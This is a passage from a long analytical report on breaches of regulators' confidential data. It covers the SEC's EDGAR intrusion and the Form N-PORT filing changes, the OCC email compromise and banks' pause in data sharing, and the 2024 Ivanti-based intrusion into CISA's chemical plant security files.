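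Clayton defended the timing to the Senate, saying that he had gone public once he knew that the intruders had seen unpublished filings and might have profited from them, even though the investigation was unfinished. That makes a delay of about a month seem reasonable. The silence in 2016 is harder to defend, but it was probably due more to ignorance than concealment, because the technical staff seem to have treated the incident as a software fault that they had fixed. Companies might still have resented that silence when the SEC announced in April 2018 that the former Yahoo would pay $35 million for failing to tell investors about a data breach.

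In July 2017, shortly before Clayton learned of the intrusion, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the SEC might fail to detect some unauthorised activity on its systems, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The warning did not single out EDGAR.

### What the Inspector General found

Clayton asked the SEC's Inspector General to examine the intrusion and the response to it. The office gave the commissioners its findings on the intrusion in July 2018 and has kept them confidential. On 21 September 2018 it issued Report 550, a broader evaluation of EDGAR's security from fiscal year 2015 to 2017.

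*The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2018), a memorandum from Inspector General Carl Hoecker to Clayton, contains the main findings. Hoecker's office found that the governance of EDGAR had not matched the system's importance to the agency. Some controls meant to prevent intrusions were missing, and others did not work as designed. The SEC also lacked an effective process for handling incidents. These weaknesses may have made security incidents more likely, and they hampered the response. The report made 14 recommendations.

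The SEC's own lawyers had reached similar conclusions. Clayton told Congress in June 2018 that their review had found technical, procedural and organisational failings, which together delayed the agency in recognising the intrusion and how serious it was. The review also concluded that staff across the agency should have been more aware of the risks of collecting and storing sensitive data. Better software would not have been enough, because someone had to realise that a fault in a testing tool could expose market-moving earnings, and then tell people with the authority to act.

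In response to the intrusion, the SEC created the post of chief risk officer and set up a separate office to run EDGAR. It rewrote its plan for reporting incidents to senior officials and held exercises to practise it. Its enforcement division, Inspector General and technology staff began sharing more information about cyber incidents. The SEC also had specialists attack its systems to look for weaknesses, and examined EDGAR's source code for further defects. In April 2018 it stopped collecting social security numbers and dates of birth on several forms because it had decided it did not need them.

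Hoecker's office also found a risk of leaks through the outside lawyers, accountants and other experts to whom the Enforcement Division often gives confidential material. Auditors checked 21 of the division's contracts and found that more than half of the 113 people reported as working on them had either signed no confidentiality agreement or signed one only after starting. On one contract, 11 of the 12 signed agreements were late by an average of 305 days. The auditors found no case in which an unauthorised person had seen the material, but securing the SEC's servers protects confidential files less if the agency then sends them to people who haven't agreed to protect them.

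### Form N-PORT and the value of old data

The intrusion also made the SEC reconsider a large new collection of confidential data. On 13 October 2016, the month the alleged thefts stopped, the commissioners adopted Form N-PORT, which requires most US investment funds open to the public, other than money market funds, to report all their holdings monthly. Funds would file each report within 30 days of the month's end. The SEC would publish the report for the last month of each quarter after a further 30 days and keep the other two confidential.

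Fund holdings are sensitive because large funds often build up or sell a position over days or weeks. A trader who knows what a fund is buying can buy first and sell to it at a higher price, at the expense of the fund's investors. A rival could also copy the manager's strategy without paying for the research. Monthly reporting would triple the data the SEC received, and commenters had warned about its security before the commissioners voted. The SEC later said it had made its decision using the cybersecurity information "then available", but that information was incomplete because at least one commissioner did not know about the EDGAR intrusion.

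In October 2017, Clayton ordered a review of what data the agency collected through EDGAR and whether EDGAR was the right channel for it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Provides Update on EDGAR System Cyber Intrusion*. On 8 December the SEC postponed N-PORT filing by nine months. Part of the SEC's explanation, in its *Investment Company Reporting Modernization* (2017), was that planned security improvements might slow EDGAR down and stop it from processing so many complex reports on time. The agency wanted to finish and test the improvements first.

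Fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets still had to compile the data starting in mid-2018, but they kept it in their own records, where SEC staff could inspect it. Smaller groups got an equivalent delay and did not have to compile anything in the meantime. The delay did not reduce the information available to investors, because funds continued to publish their holdings on an older quarterly form.

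In February 2019, before any fund had filed under the original timetable, the SEC made a version of this arrangement permanent. Its *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019) let funds file all three monthly reports together, up to 60 days after the end of the quarter. A fund must still have each month's data in its own records within 30 days and produce it promptly if the SEC asks.

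Under the original rule, a fund whose quarter runs from January to March would have had to send the SEC its January holdings by 2 March, when they were 30 days old. Under the 2019 rule, it can send them as late as 30 May, when they are almost four months old. The fund files its March report at the same time, and that report becomes public immediately, apart from a few confidential items such as how easily the fund could sell each holding. A thief who broke into EDGAR that day would find the January and February holdings, but anyone could already read the more recent ones for March.

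The change reduces the risk because the SEC no longer has to keep the March report secret for a month before publishing it, and the reports that do stay secret are less useful to traders. The older data still has some value, since comparing the three months could reveal how a manager trades. The SEC had also used delay in 2011, when it created a confidential form for private funds. It gave advisers more time than it had first proposed and noted that this would make the information less sensitive.

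The SEC had recognised in 2016 that delaying the reports would make them less useful to its staff, and a fund's holdings can change a great deal in four months. In a market crisis, staff can ask funds for the records, but contacting hundreds of fund groups is slower than searching one database. A separate form gives the SEC faster notice when a fund has certain problems turning its assets into cash. Leaving the newest data with the funds also means relying on their security, although a thief would have to break into many firms to collect what EDGAR would have held in one place.

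This remedy would not have protected Public Company 1. The company published its results half an hour after the test filing, and they were of no use to thieves after that, so it would have been better to leave the real figures out of the test. Collecting less data in this way is part of data minimisation, which is a more general remedy than delay.

The 2019 rule also addressed mistakes by filers. A fund must now state whether each report is public or confidential, and EDGAR rejects the filing if the statement does not match the type of form. The SEC suggested that funds file the public report on a different day from the confidential ones to make mix-ups less likely.

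### The reversal in 2024 and the proposal of 2026

On 28 August 2024 the SEC decided to return to monthly filing within 30 days, and to publish every month's holdings instead of every third month's. It wanted more current information for its own supervision and investors. An industry group, the Registered Funds Association, challenged the decision in a federal appeals court that October, mainly over the more frequent publication. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The SEC then delayed the 2024 changes until 17 November 2027, and until May 2028 for smaller fund groups.

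The SEC's *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), published in February, proposes a compromise in which funds would file each monthly report within 45 days and the SEC would again publish only the last report of each quarter. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the aim was to give funds more time and publish their holdings less often while "retaining insight" into their portfolios, as quoted in Simpson Thacher's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Form N-PORT and Extends Compliance Dates* (2026). The proposal was still pending in May 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted it since.

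The table applies each version to the same January-to-March quarter in a non-leap year and assumes the fund files on the last permitted date. The final column gives the age of the most recent full report that a thief could find in EDGAR before the report was published.

| Version | January report due | March report due | What the SEC publishes | Age of newest secret report on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
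| 2016 rule, replaced before filing began | 2 March | 30 April | March report, on 30 May | 30 days |
| 2019 rule, still in force | 30 May | 30 May | March report, on filing | 91 days |
| 2024 changes, postponed to November 2027 | 2 March | 30 April | Every report, 60 days after the month's end | 30 days |
| 2026 proposal | 17 March | 15 May | March report, on 30 May | 45 days |

The 2026 proposal would give up much of the protection that the SEC introduced after the EDGAR intrusion. The agency would again receive confidential reports while their data was fairly recent, and it would have to protect the March report for about two weeks before publishing it. Under the 2024 changes, a thief could get even more recent data, 30 days old instead of 45, but each report would stay confidential for only about a month before the SEC published it.

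The SEC's reasons have also changed. In 2019 it was mainly worried about keeping sensitive data on EDGAR. In the overview of its 2026 proposal, it discusses filing errors, the burden on funds and the risk that traders will work out a fund's strategy from published reports, but not the risk of theft. Traders who exploit published holdings and thieves who steal unpublished ones can harm a fund in much the same way. Less frequent publication protects funds against the traders but leaves the SEC with more unpublished data to keep secret.

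### Who can log in to EDGAR

The SEC took longer to change how companies log in. Each company used to have one login, which Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman from 2021 to January 2025, compared to a family sharing the password for a film streaming service, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Nobody could tell from the login which employee or contractor had used it, and a former employee who remembered the codes might still get in.

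EDGAR Next replaced these shared logins. According to the SEC, companies must name the people who may file for them, and each person needs an individual account with Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and a second proof of identity. Most companies need at least two administrators, who must confirm every year that the list of authorized people is correct. IR Impact's *EDGAR Next* (2025) gives the compliance deadline as 15 September 2025. The sign-in rules also apply to test filings, at least in the trial version that XBRL US (2025), a data standards group, described that June.

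These controls protect against the use of a stolen or borrowed company login. They might not have stopped the 2016 hackers, who allegedly bypassed the login altogether, so the work on EDGAR's code and monitoring was the more direct response to the intrusion.

Individual logins may do more for the integrity of filings. In another case that Hoecker described, a man's false EDGAR filing announced a takeover bid and moved the target company's share price. He received a two-year prison sentence and had to forfeit less than $4,000. Tying every filing to an identified person should make such fraud harder, although a fraudster could still try to get an account under a false identity.

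The SEC's wider security has improved more slowly. In a required annual review for fiscal year 2017, Hoecker's office scored the agency at level 2 or 3 in all five areas it assessed, below the level needed for an "effective" rating. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation* (2026) found progress, but the agency's information security programme still did not earn that rating.

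## The email breach at the US bank regulator OCC, 2023 to 2025

The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of the largest US banks, exposed submissions that had accumulated in employees' email, whereas the SEC hackers took files from a system built to receive them. Intruders had access to the OCC's email for about 21 months, and after discovering them the agency took weeks to determine how sensitive the emails were. Several banks then stopped sending the OCC information electronically, an option that drug makers did not have with the EMA.

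### What banks send their examiners

The OCC, a bureau of the US Treasury, oversees more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to Sagalow (2025), a reporter at S&P Global. In a letter to the Treasury, SIFMA (2025), a trade association for the securities industry, and three other financial groups said that OCC examiners make an average of 100 requests for material before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. A quarter of the requests made during examinations duplicated those of other agencies.

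Much of this material concerns a bank's finances. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks also regularly send the OCC descriptions of their cyber defences, assessments of their vulnerabilities and the contents of national security letters. The government uses these letters to demand information from banks in counterterrorism and espionage investigations, and they can identify people who are secretly under investigation. The reporters' sources were anonymous, and the OCC does not appear to have confirmed that the intruders saw any such letter.

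Unlike stolen earnings figures, a description of a bank's weak points stays useful to an attacker until the bank fixes them, which may take years.

The OCC already had channels for confidential files, including a web portal called BankNet and a service called Large File Transfer, but banks and examiners also used email because it was quicker. An emailed attachment stayed in the recipient's mailbox until someone moved or deleted it, so the mailboxes gradually became an unplanned, uncatalogued archive of submissions. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow that she would have hoped the OCC knew to move such information somewhere safer, but that this is extremely difficult for people who email so much.

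### Twenty-one months in the mailboxes

The intruders used a service account, which is an account meant for software and not for a person. This one had administrator's privileges, and through it they could open other people's mail. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, drew on a draft letter from the OCC to Congress and two anonymous sources. They put the loss at about 103 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, starting in May 2023. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers, who rank just below the head of the agency, and of supervisors of international banking. (SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* dates the earliest messages to June 2023.)

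Those figures work out to about 1,450 emails per mailbox, or between two and three a day over the whole period. Senior officials surely receive more than that, so the intruders may have picked out the messages that interested them, or had access to some mailboxes for only part of the time.

Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, discovered the intrusion. On 11 February 2025 one of its security teams told the OCC that the service account was interacting with users' mailboxes in unusual ways. Investigators traced the account's logins to a commercial virtual private network, which hides a user's location. On 12 February the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account. In a letter to bank chief executives that April, the OCC (2025) reported that two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, had found no sign that the intruder had moved into other OCC systems.

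After the alert, the OCC analysed its email logs back to 2022 and identified which messages the intruder had accessed. The agency therefore probably had evidence of the intrusion for most of the 21 months, but nobody there had recognised it.

The OCC has not publicly explained how the intruder got control of the account. Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". The mention of missed findings suggests that someone inside the agency may have pointed out the weakness earlier. A contractor managed the email system, and the OCC told the banks it had tightened its oversight of that work.

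No government body appears to have named a culprit. Chinese state hackers had broken into the Treasury's network in a breach revealed in December 2024, but Murphy and Bleiberg's sources could not tell whether the two cases were connected. In their letter to the Treasury, the trade associations treat the OCC breach as one of a series of attacks by foreign states, but give no evidence. The hackers read emails undetected for nearly two years, which looks more like espionage than extortion but is weak evidence against any particular country.

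It is also unclear what the intruders did with the emails. In April 2025 the OCC was still checking whether any of the information had reached the dark web, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. Scott Weinberg, head of the security company Neovera, told SC Media that a criminal who knew which banks were weakest, and where, could "cherry pick" targets. Others feared extortion. No public report seems to link an attack on a bank to the stolen emails, but an attacked bank might not be able to tell how the attacker had learned of its weakness.

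### From "no indication of any impact" to a major incident

The OCC (2025) first told the public about the intrusion on 26 February, two weeks after confirming it. It said it had "identified, isolated and resolved" a security incident involving an administrative account and a "limited number" of email accounts. It also said there was no indication "of any impact to the financial sector at this time".

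On 8 April the OCC (2025) announced that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in its examinations. The day before, in consultation with the Treasury, it had classified the breach as a "major incident", which legally required it to notify Congress. According to Banking Dive, the category covers incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Kristen Baldwin, the OCC's chief information officer, cited likely harm to public confidence as the ground for the classification in her draft letter to Congress.

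The facts of the intrusion did not change between the two announcements. Robertson and colleagues report that officials at first believed the breach was smaller than it was. The OCC had also begun reading the stolen messages only in mid-February, so it had no indication of harm on the 26th partly because it did not yet know what most of them contained, and it could have said so. Anyone who knew that the intruder had been in senior supervisors' mailboxes would have expected them to contain banks' confidential information. The phrase "limited number" also gave a poor idea of the scale of the loss, as it had when the EMA used it in 2020.

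The unplanned buildup of documents in mailboxes also slowed the OCC's efforts to warn the banks. Unlike a filing system, mailboxes don't record which firm submitted each document, so the agency brought in data scientists and outside firms to go through the messages and attachments. In mid-April it had identified the messages but was still working out whose information they contained. It promised to tell every bank which email domains appeared in the stolen mail, so that banks could check their own records for what they had sent.

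Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from Bloomberg's report on 8 April, according to Robertson and colleagues. Hood wrote to their chief executives six days later.

### The banks that stopped sending

By 15 April, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had paused sharing information electronically with the OCC, according to people familiar with the matter. Robertson and colleagues report that the banks were worried about risks to their own networks. This concern was reasonable even after the OCC had closed the account, because a hacker who has read a regulator's correspondence can write convincing emails in its name.

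Reports about Bank of America differ. Banking Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the bank had also paused data sharing. Citing Bloomberg, Bursztynsky reports in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* that the bank was moving its data to electronic channels it considered more secure. The bank may have stopped using one channel while setting up another.

Citigroup carried on as before. A source told Banking Dive that the bank had not usually emailed classified information, so it had less reason to change. An OCC consent order, a formal agreement to correct problems, also put Citigroup under closer supervision than its peers. This may have made it less willing to quarrel with the agency, although nobody at the bank has said so.

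The pause extended beyond the banks named in the headlines. SIFMA and its partners wrote in June that "many firms" had disconnected from OCC systems. They also complained that some examiners still expected firms to send sensitive files through the existing channels while headquarters was investigating the breach.

### Why a supervised bank could refuse

A bank must let examiners see its records, but that is not the same as having to email them copies. Before supervision became digital, examiners read a bank's books on its premises. The OCC told Robertson and colleagues that its on-site examiners still had access to the information they needed. A large bank could therefore shut off electronic transfers without, at least by its own account, obstructing its regulator. Sources that share data by choice are freer to stop, as rating agencies did when they suspended their data feeds after the 2026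 theft from the US insurance regulators' shared data store.

Banks also had competing obligations. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer now in private practice, told Sagalow that the pause wasn't "crazy", because banks owe confidentiality to other parties by law and contract. Regulators also tell banks in their own guidance to identify and control the risks of dealing with third parties. SIFMA and its partners argued that regulators are a critical third party and that banks had followed their usual procedures for one that had suffered a breach. The comparison is imperfect, since a bank can drop a careless supplier but not its supervisor. Still, it would be odd for the OCC to punish a bank for caution that it would demand in any other case.

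David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, sympathised with the banks' worries about security but told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

### What replaced email, and for how long

Encrypted platforms for exchanging files were more practical than the paper and flash drives that advisers mentioned. In response to the news, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, confirmed that it already used a secure email portal for most supervisory correspondence. The OCC had BankNet and Large File Transfer, but banks wanted proof that these were safe, so it asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike to examine both.

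No bank appears to have announced when it resumed normal sharing. On 9 June 2025, almost four months after the discovery, banks were still reconnecting. By then the OCC had supplied independent assurances about some of its systems. SIFMA and its partners argued that forcing banks to reconnect fully before they had completed their own checks could make them break their own risk policies. By July 2026 direct transfers had generally resumed, with banks again frequently uploading documents to regulators' portals and emailing others, according to SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), written with other trade associations.

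The dedicated channels also had a flaw, which a security researcher reported on 25 February 2026. It affected BankNet, Large File Transfer and seven related systems. The OCC (2026) had invited such reports under a policy that permits good-faith testing. It fixed the flaw the next day and took the systems offline. After reviewing months of activity logs with Treasury staff, the OCC (2026) announced that only the researcher had gained access and that no data had left the systems, and it restored the service.

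This outcome was much better than that of the email breach, and the OCC disclosed the flaw far more promptly. But the assurance covers only a "designated time frame", which the OCC did not specify. The flaw was discovered after the reviews the OCC ordered from Mandiant and CrowdStrike in 2025. Those reviews may have missed it, or a later change to the software may have introduced it. Moving files from email to a portal gives a regulator better control over them but still leaves many banks' confidential information in one place.

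### What the OCC changed and what banks asked for

The OCC reset every credential in its Microsoft system and began to align the system's settings with the federal government's security baseline. It sought outside lawyers to review its security policies and another independent party to examine how it handles incidents. From 2 June 2025, it put a new senior deputy comptroller in charge of technology and security, with a seat on the agency's executive committee (OCC, 2025). The detailed findings of the reviews do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which internal warnings, if any, the agency missed.

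SIFMA and its partners wanted changes at all the financial regulators. They asked the Treasury to:

- hold the agencies to security standards like those for banks;
- let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems;
- have agencies tell banks about breaches within 72 hours;
- consolidate overlapping examinations.

The associations also wanted regulators to purge the highly sensitive information they already held. In 2022, after an earlier wave of federal breaches, a joint working group of regulators and industry had already recommended better data protection and 72-hour notice, and the associations complained that the agencies had not acted on these recommendations.

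The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC replied in July 2026 with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. They invite banks to identify requested documents that the banks consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and succession plans. The agencies will then consider reading the material at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. Examiners can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve.

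That partly meets the second and third requests. The agencies did not agree to consolidate examinations and offered only a general commitment to data security standards. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts the agencies' promise to report breaches within 72 hours, made in an unenforceable memo, with the binding rule that requires banks to report serious breaches within 36 hours.

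The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because the 72 hours begin only when an agency has good reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed its intrusion on 12 February 2025 and was still trying to identify the affected banks in mid-April. Under the new wording, it could have told them nothing for those two months without breaking its promise. In its press release, the Federal Reserve (2026) described the commitment as notice within 72 hours "after discovery", which would be much better for banks, but the statement itself contains the narrower wording.

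The American Bankers Association, quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), called the changes "meaningful progress".

### Whether examinations suffered

The breach disrupted the flow of information to the OCC. Large banks stopped using its electronic channels, some for months, and examiners asked for files in ways that banks no longer trusted. Some answers must have arrived late or in a less convenient form.

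Evidence that supervision got worse as a result is much harder to find. Nobody appears to have identified an examination that the OCC postponed, or a problem at a bank that it missed, because of the pause. Weber's "breakdown" was a judgement about the agency's authority, made within days of the first reports. The OCC said its examiners kept their access, but it had a strong reason to say so. The lack of known failures is only weak evidence that supervision held up, because examination findings are confidential and a missed weakness might not show for years.

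The lasting changes in what banks share could matter more than the pause. SIFMA's 2026 paper, based partly on a survey of financial institutions, reports that some institutions give only oral briefings on especially sensitive subjects or decline to provide certain files. It does not give numbers or show that these practices began with the breach. SIFMA and its co-authors want tighter limits on sharing than regulators have agreed to. They argue that banks should never send out penetration test results or detailed network diagrams, and that the harm from leaked succession plans outweighs any examiner's need to see them.

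Some of these methods would hinder examiners more than others. An examiner who reads the complete test results on the bank's own computer learns as much as one who receives a copy, although comparing several banks takes more work. SIFMA recommends screenshots instead of spreadsheets because their data is harder to extract, but this also makes the calculations harder for an examiner to check. If a bank chooses the excerpts or writes the summary, it can leave out the worst parts, and an oral briefing may leave no document to compare with the bank's later claims.

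The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says in a statement on the July 2026 approach (BPI) that banks can keep control of highly sensitive data within their own systems. Examinations can still be thorough if examiners can insist on seeing the originals, which the three agencies say they can. But examiners may insist less often when each copy requires a discussion with the bank and a superior's approval. The agencies could test this by comparing examinations before and after the change, but they do not appear to have published such a comparison.

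## The 2024 intrusion into the US store of chemical plant security plans

US chemical plants, like banks, had to describe their weaknesses to a federal agency. A stolen plant file could be more dangerous than a stolen bank file, because someone could use it to release a toxic gas or steal ingredients for a bomb. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), held the plant files. In January 2024, six months after CISA's legal authority to demand the files had lapsed, an intruder broke into the remote-access device in front of the system that stored them. CISA found no sign that the intruder had taken anything, but could not rule it out.

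### What plants sent to CISA

The programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. Plants filed their documents through an online portal, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). The portal's second version dates from September 2016, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)*.

Any plant that held more than a set quantity of one of about 300 listed chemicals first filed a "Top-Screen", a survey of its chemicals and how it stored them. By late 2020, CISA had received these surveys from more than 42,000 facilities. It used them to identify the plants where an attack would do the most harm, which numbered about 3,200 in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office.

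These high-risk plants then had to file a vulnerability assessment, which identified their critical assets and any security gaps, such as untrained staff. They also filed a site security plan, which set out the measures they had taken or intended to take. The plans covered alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that each plant was following its plan.

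From December 2015, plants could also send the names and birth dates of workers and unescorted visitors to CISA, which checked them against the government's terrorist watchlist.

### Why the files could guide an attack

Someone planning to attack a chemical plant would want to know which sites hold enough of a dangerous substance, where they keep it and what stands in the way. CISA asked plants much the same questions, because it had to think like an attacker to judge whether their defences were good enough. The more candid and detailed an assessment was, the more it would help either reader. Plants could not simply leave out the dangerous details, since inspectors needed them too. (Tests of what a dangerous AI model can do raise a similar problem.)

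CISA officials told the GAO that inspectors had found intrusion alarms that nobody was monitoring and poor controls over mislabelled chemicals. An attacker who read about such a weakness before the plant fixed it would know how to get in. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals.

After the intrusion, DHS played down this danger. In an April 2024 notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) later published, it wrote that much of the information in the surveys, assessments and plans "may be publicly available". That is plausible for a fence visible from the road, but much less so for a plant's own analysis of its weak points. The government had also classed the files as "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information", which people could read only if they had completed special training and needed the information for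 their work. Coyle points out in *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information* that these rules bound the plants as well as officials.

### The break-in of January 2024

Users reached CSAT through Ivanti Connect Secure, a commercial product that lets people connect to an organisation's internal network from outside. In early January 2024, CISA, Ivanti and several security firms warned that hackers were exploiting two zero-days in it. Ivanti offered customers only temporary protections until it released its first patches at the end of the month. On 19 January CISA issued an emergency directive that told federal agencies how to protect their Ivanti devices.

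Four days later, according to CISA, the intrusion into its own system began. The intruder installed a webshell, a program that lets someone run commands on a device over the internet, and used it several times over two days. On 25 and 26 January, a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors alerted the agency, which took CSAT offline. Outsiders discovered this intrusion, as Microsoft discovered the one at the OCC a year later.

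The same flaws let someone into a second system, the CISA Gateway. It holds information about how parts of US infrastructure depend on each other, according to The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*.

On 31 January, five days after it isolated CSAT, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect their Ivanti devices by 2 February. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* explains that attackers had found ways around the earlier protections.

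CISA has not publicly identified the intruder. DHS told Congress that the tactics were consistent with those of state-sponsored hackers who had exploited Ivanti products. This is weak evidence of state involvement, because criminals also began trying to use the flaws once they became public.

### What "no evidence of exfiltration" meant

In a letter to plants dated 20 June 2024, CISA (2024) wrote that its completed investigation had found no access beyond the Ivanti device and no exfiltration from CSAT. CISA had limited records to examine, so this finding offers only limited reassurance.

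DHS told Congress that CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" because of "limited visibility within the antiquated CSAT". Cybersecurity Dive reported that Kelly Murray, the CISA official who signed the letter to plants, also said in a webinar that the agency could not rule out unauthorised access. The agency declined to say what the intruder had done with the webshell.

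Evidence from the Ivanti device was also unreliable. CISA knew of cases in which intruders had hidden their traces on such devices, and it found in its own laboratory tests that Ivanti's checking tool could miss a compromise. CISA has not said whether this intruder hid any traces.

CISA's other reassurance was that it had encrypted everything in CSAT with AES-256, a standard method that nobody is known to be able to break without the key. But investigators found copies of the keys inside the CSAT environment. CISA believed the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder, and told plants that the keys were "hidden from the type of access" the intruder had. It did not tell them in the letter that copies were stored in the same system as the files. The encryption therefore protected the files only if the intruder had got no further than CISA believed, and CISA's limited records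 could not fully confirm that.

Encrypting stored files also does little to stop someone who logs in with a real user's password, because the system decrypts files for its users. In other attacks on Ivanti devices, hackers had stolen login details and used them to get further into the victims' networks. CISA found no evidence of this at CSAT but still advised users to change any password they had also used elsewhere.

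The intruder probably did not take the plans. The intrusion lasted days, compared with 21 months at the OCC, and investigators found no trace of movement beyond the device. Coyle, who writes about chemical security, noted in 2025 that nobody had identified a protected file that the intruder exposed, although this relies on the same incomplete records. CISA advised plants to maintain their security and address weaknesses "according to their normal procedures", but a plant that had described a serious gap and not yet closed it had good reason to move faster.

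### Five months before plants were told

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, first reported the breach in March 2024. CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline but would not name them. The Record's *Senate leader demands answers from CISA on Ivanti-enabled hack of sensitive systems* points out that the advisory CISA published about the Ivanti flaws on 29 February did not mention that the agency was itself a victim.

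DHS classified the breach as a "major incident" on 25 March and notified Congress four days later. Early reports, such as CyberScoop's *Ivanti-linked breach of CISA potentially affected more than 100,000 individuals*, used the legal threshold for a major incident involving personal data, not a count of the people affected. The April notice gave the number of people in the vetting records as 506,191.

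CISA wrote to plants and individuals on 20 June, almost five months after discovering the intrusion. It had also briefed industry groups, on dates it has not published. A plant had no particular reason to change its security plan until it learned that someone else might have a copy.

The number of people notified does not appear to be public and is probably well below 506,191. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it could not write to them. It asked plants, without compensation, either to notify these people or to send CISA the contact details they had. Sending the details meant giving more personal data to an agency that had just suffered a breach. CISA also set up a website and promised identity protection services for people vetted between December 2015 and July 2023.

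Collecting less data had limited the harm but made it harder to warn people. Every vetting record contained a name and date of birth, but fewer than 1% contained more sensitive details such as a passport number. In its letter to individuals, CISA (2024) listed every kind of data a record might include without saying how rare most of them were.

The notices also made it easier for fraudsters to pose as the agency. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* (2024) warned water utilities, some of which had taken part in the programme, that phone scammers were already impersonating CISA employees. It advised staff to check any contact by calling the agency back.

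### What Senator Grassley's letters revealed

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, demanded an explanation from CISA's director, Jen Easterly, on 3 July 2024. In March 2025 he published her reply and the April notice with a second letter.

Easterly wrote that CISA had been following reports of the Ivanti flaws since early January and had "rapidly complied" with its own emergency directive, but she did not say when it complied. Either CISA applied the protections before 23 January and they failed to keep the intruder out, or it applied them later and left its own system exposed after telling other agencies to act. Grassley asked exactly when CISA had discovered the flaws and what it had done to protect each system.

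Easterly also told him that CISA had seen no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or copied records. The April notice, which she enclosed, warned that CISA could not rule out that someone had. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only her letter would have been too confident that the records were safe.

Grassley said the reply left four of his questions unanswered and three only partly answered. He still wanted the forensic findings, the notification letters and the pre-intrusion security assessment that CISA had relied on to authorise the systems to operate. CISA does not appear to have published an answer to his second letter.

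CISA could not have installed a patch in time, because none existed, but it could have disconnected the device as soon as it learned of the flaws. On 31 January it told other agencies to do the same. Unlike disconnecting a system in daily use, disconnecting CSAT would have caused little disruption, because plants no longer had to file anything.

### Files that outlived the programme

The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but that Senator Rand Paul had blocked quick passage in the Senate. CISA could no longer require plants to submit documents or admit inspectors, and the vetting of workers stopped. The files already submitted remained in place behind a device connected to the internet.

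CISA had some good reasons to keep the plants' submissions. The programme had wide support in both parties, and Congress kept funding it in the fiscal year 2024 budget, according to ALL4, an environmental consultancy. If CISA had deleted everything and Congress had then revived the programme, thousands of plants would have had to start again. Officials also still found the information useful and used it in a draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry, completed in February 2025.

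These are reasons to keep the files but not to keep them online, since CISA could have moved them to an archive with no outside connection and restored them if Congress acted. There was even less reason to keep the vetting records, because CISA could no longer use them for vetting and would have needed a new list of workers if the programme resumed. Rules on when an agency must or may delete such records are a separate problem.

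Congress had not revived the programme by September 2026. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official who had overseen chemical security, told The Record in 2024 that the breach "obviously does not help" the case for renewal, but the Senate had let the programme lapse before the breach.

In November 2024 CISA announced in its *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) that it "continues to possess and safeguard" the files and was still receiving requests to see them. Because the programme's own secrecy rules were inactive, the agency relied on a general legal duty to protect material it had received. The White House budget office approved the continued use of the access procedure in May 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA’s Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information ICR* (2025).

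The GAO then tried to examine some of the programme's data, such as the number of inspections and violations. It reported in September 2026 that CISA no longer kept the data in a readily accessible form, or in a way that reasonably ensured its quality. This does not mean that CISA had deleted the security plans, and there appears to be no public record that it has. If the plans are in a similar state, they are much less useful to the government but could still help someone attack any plant whose layout and defences have not changed.

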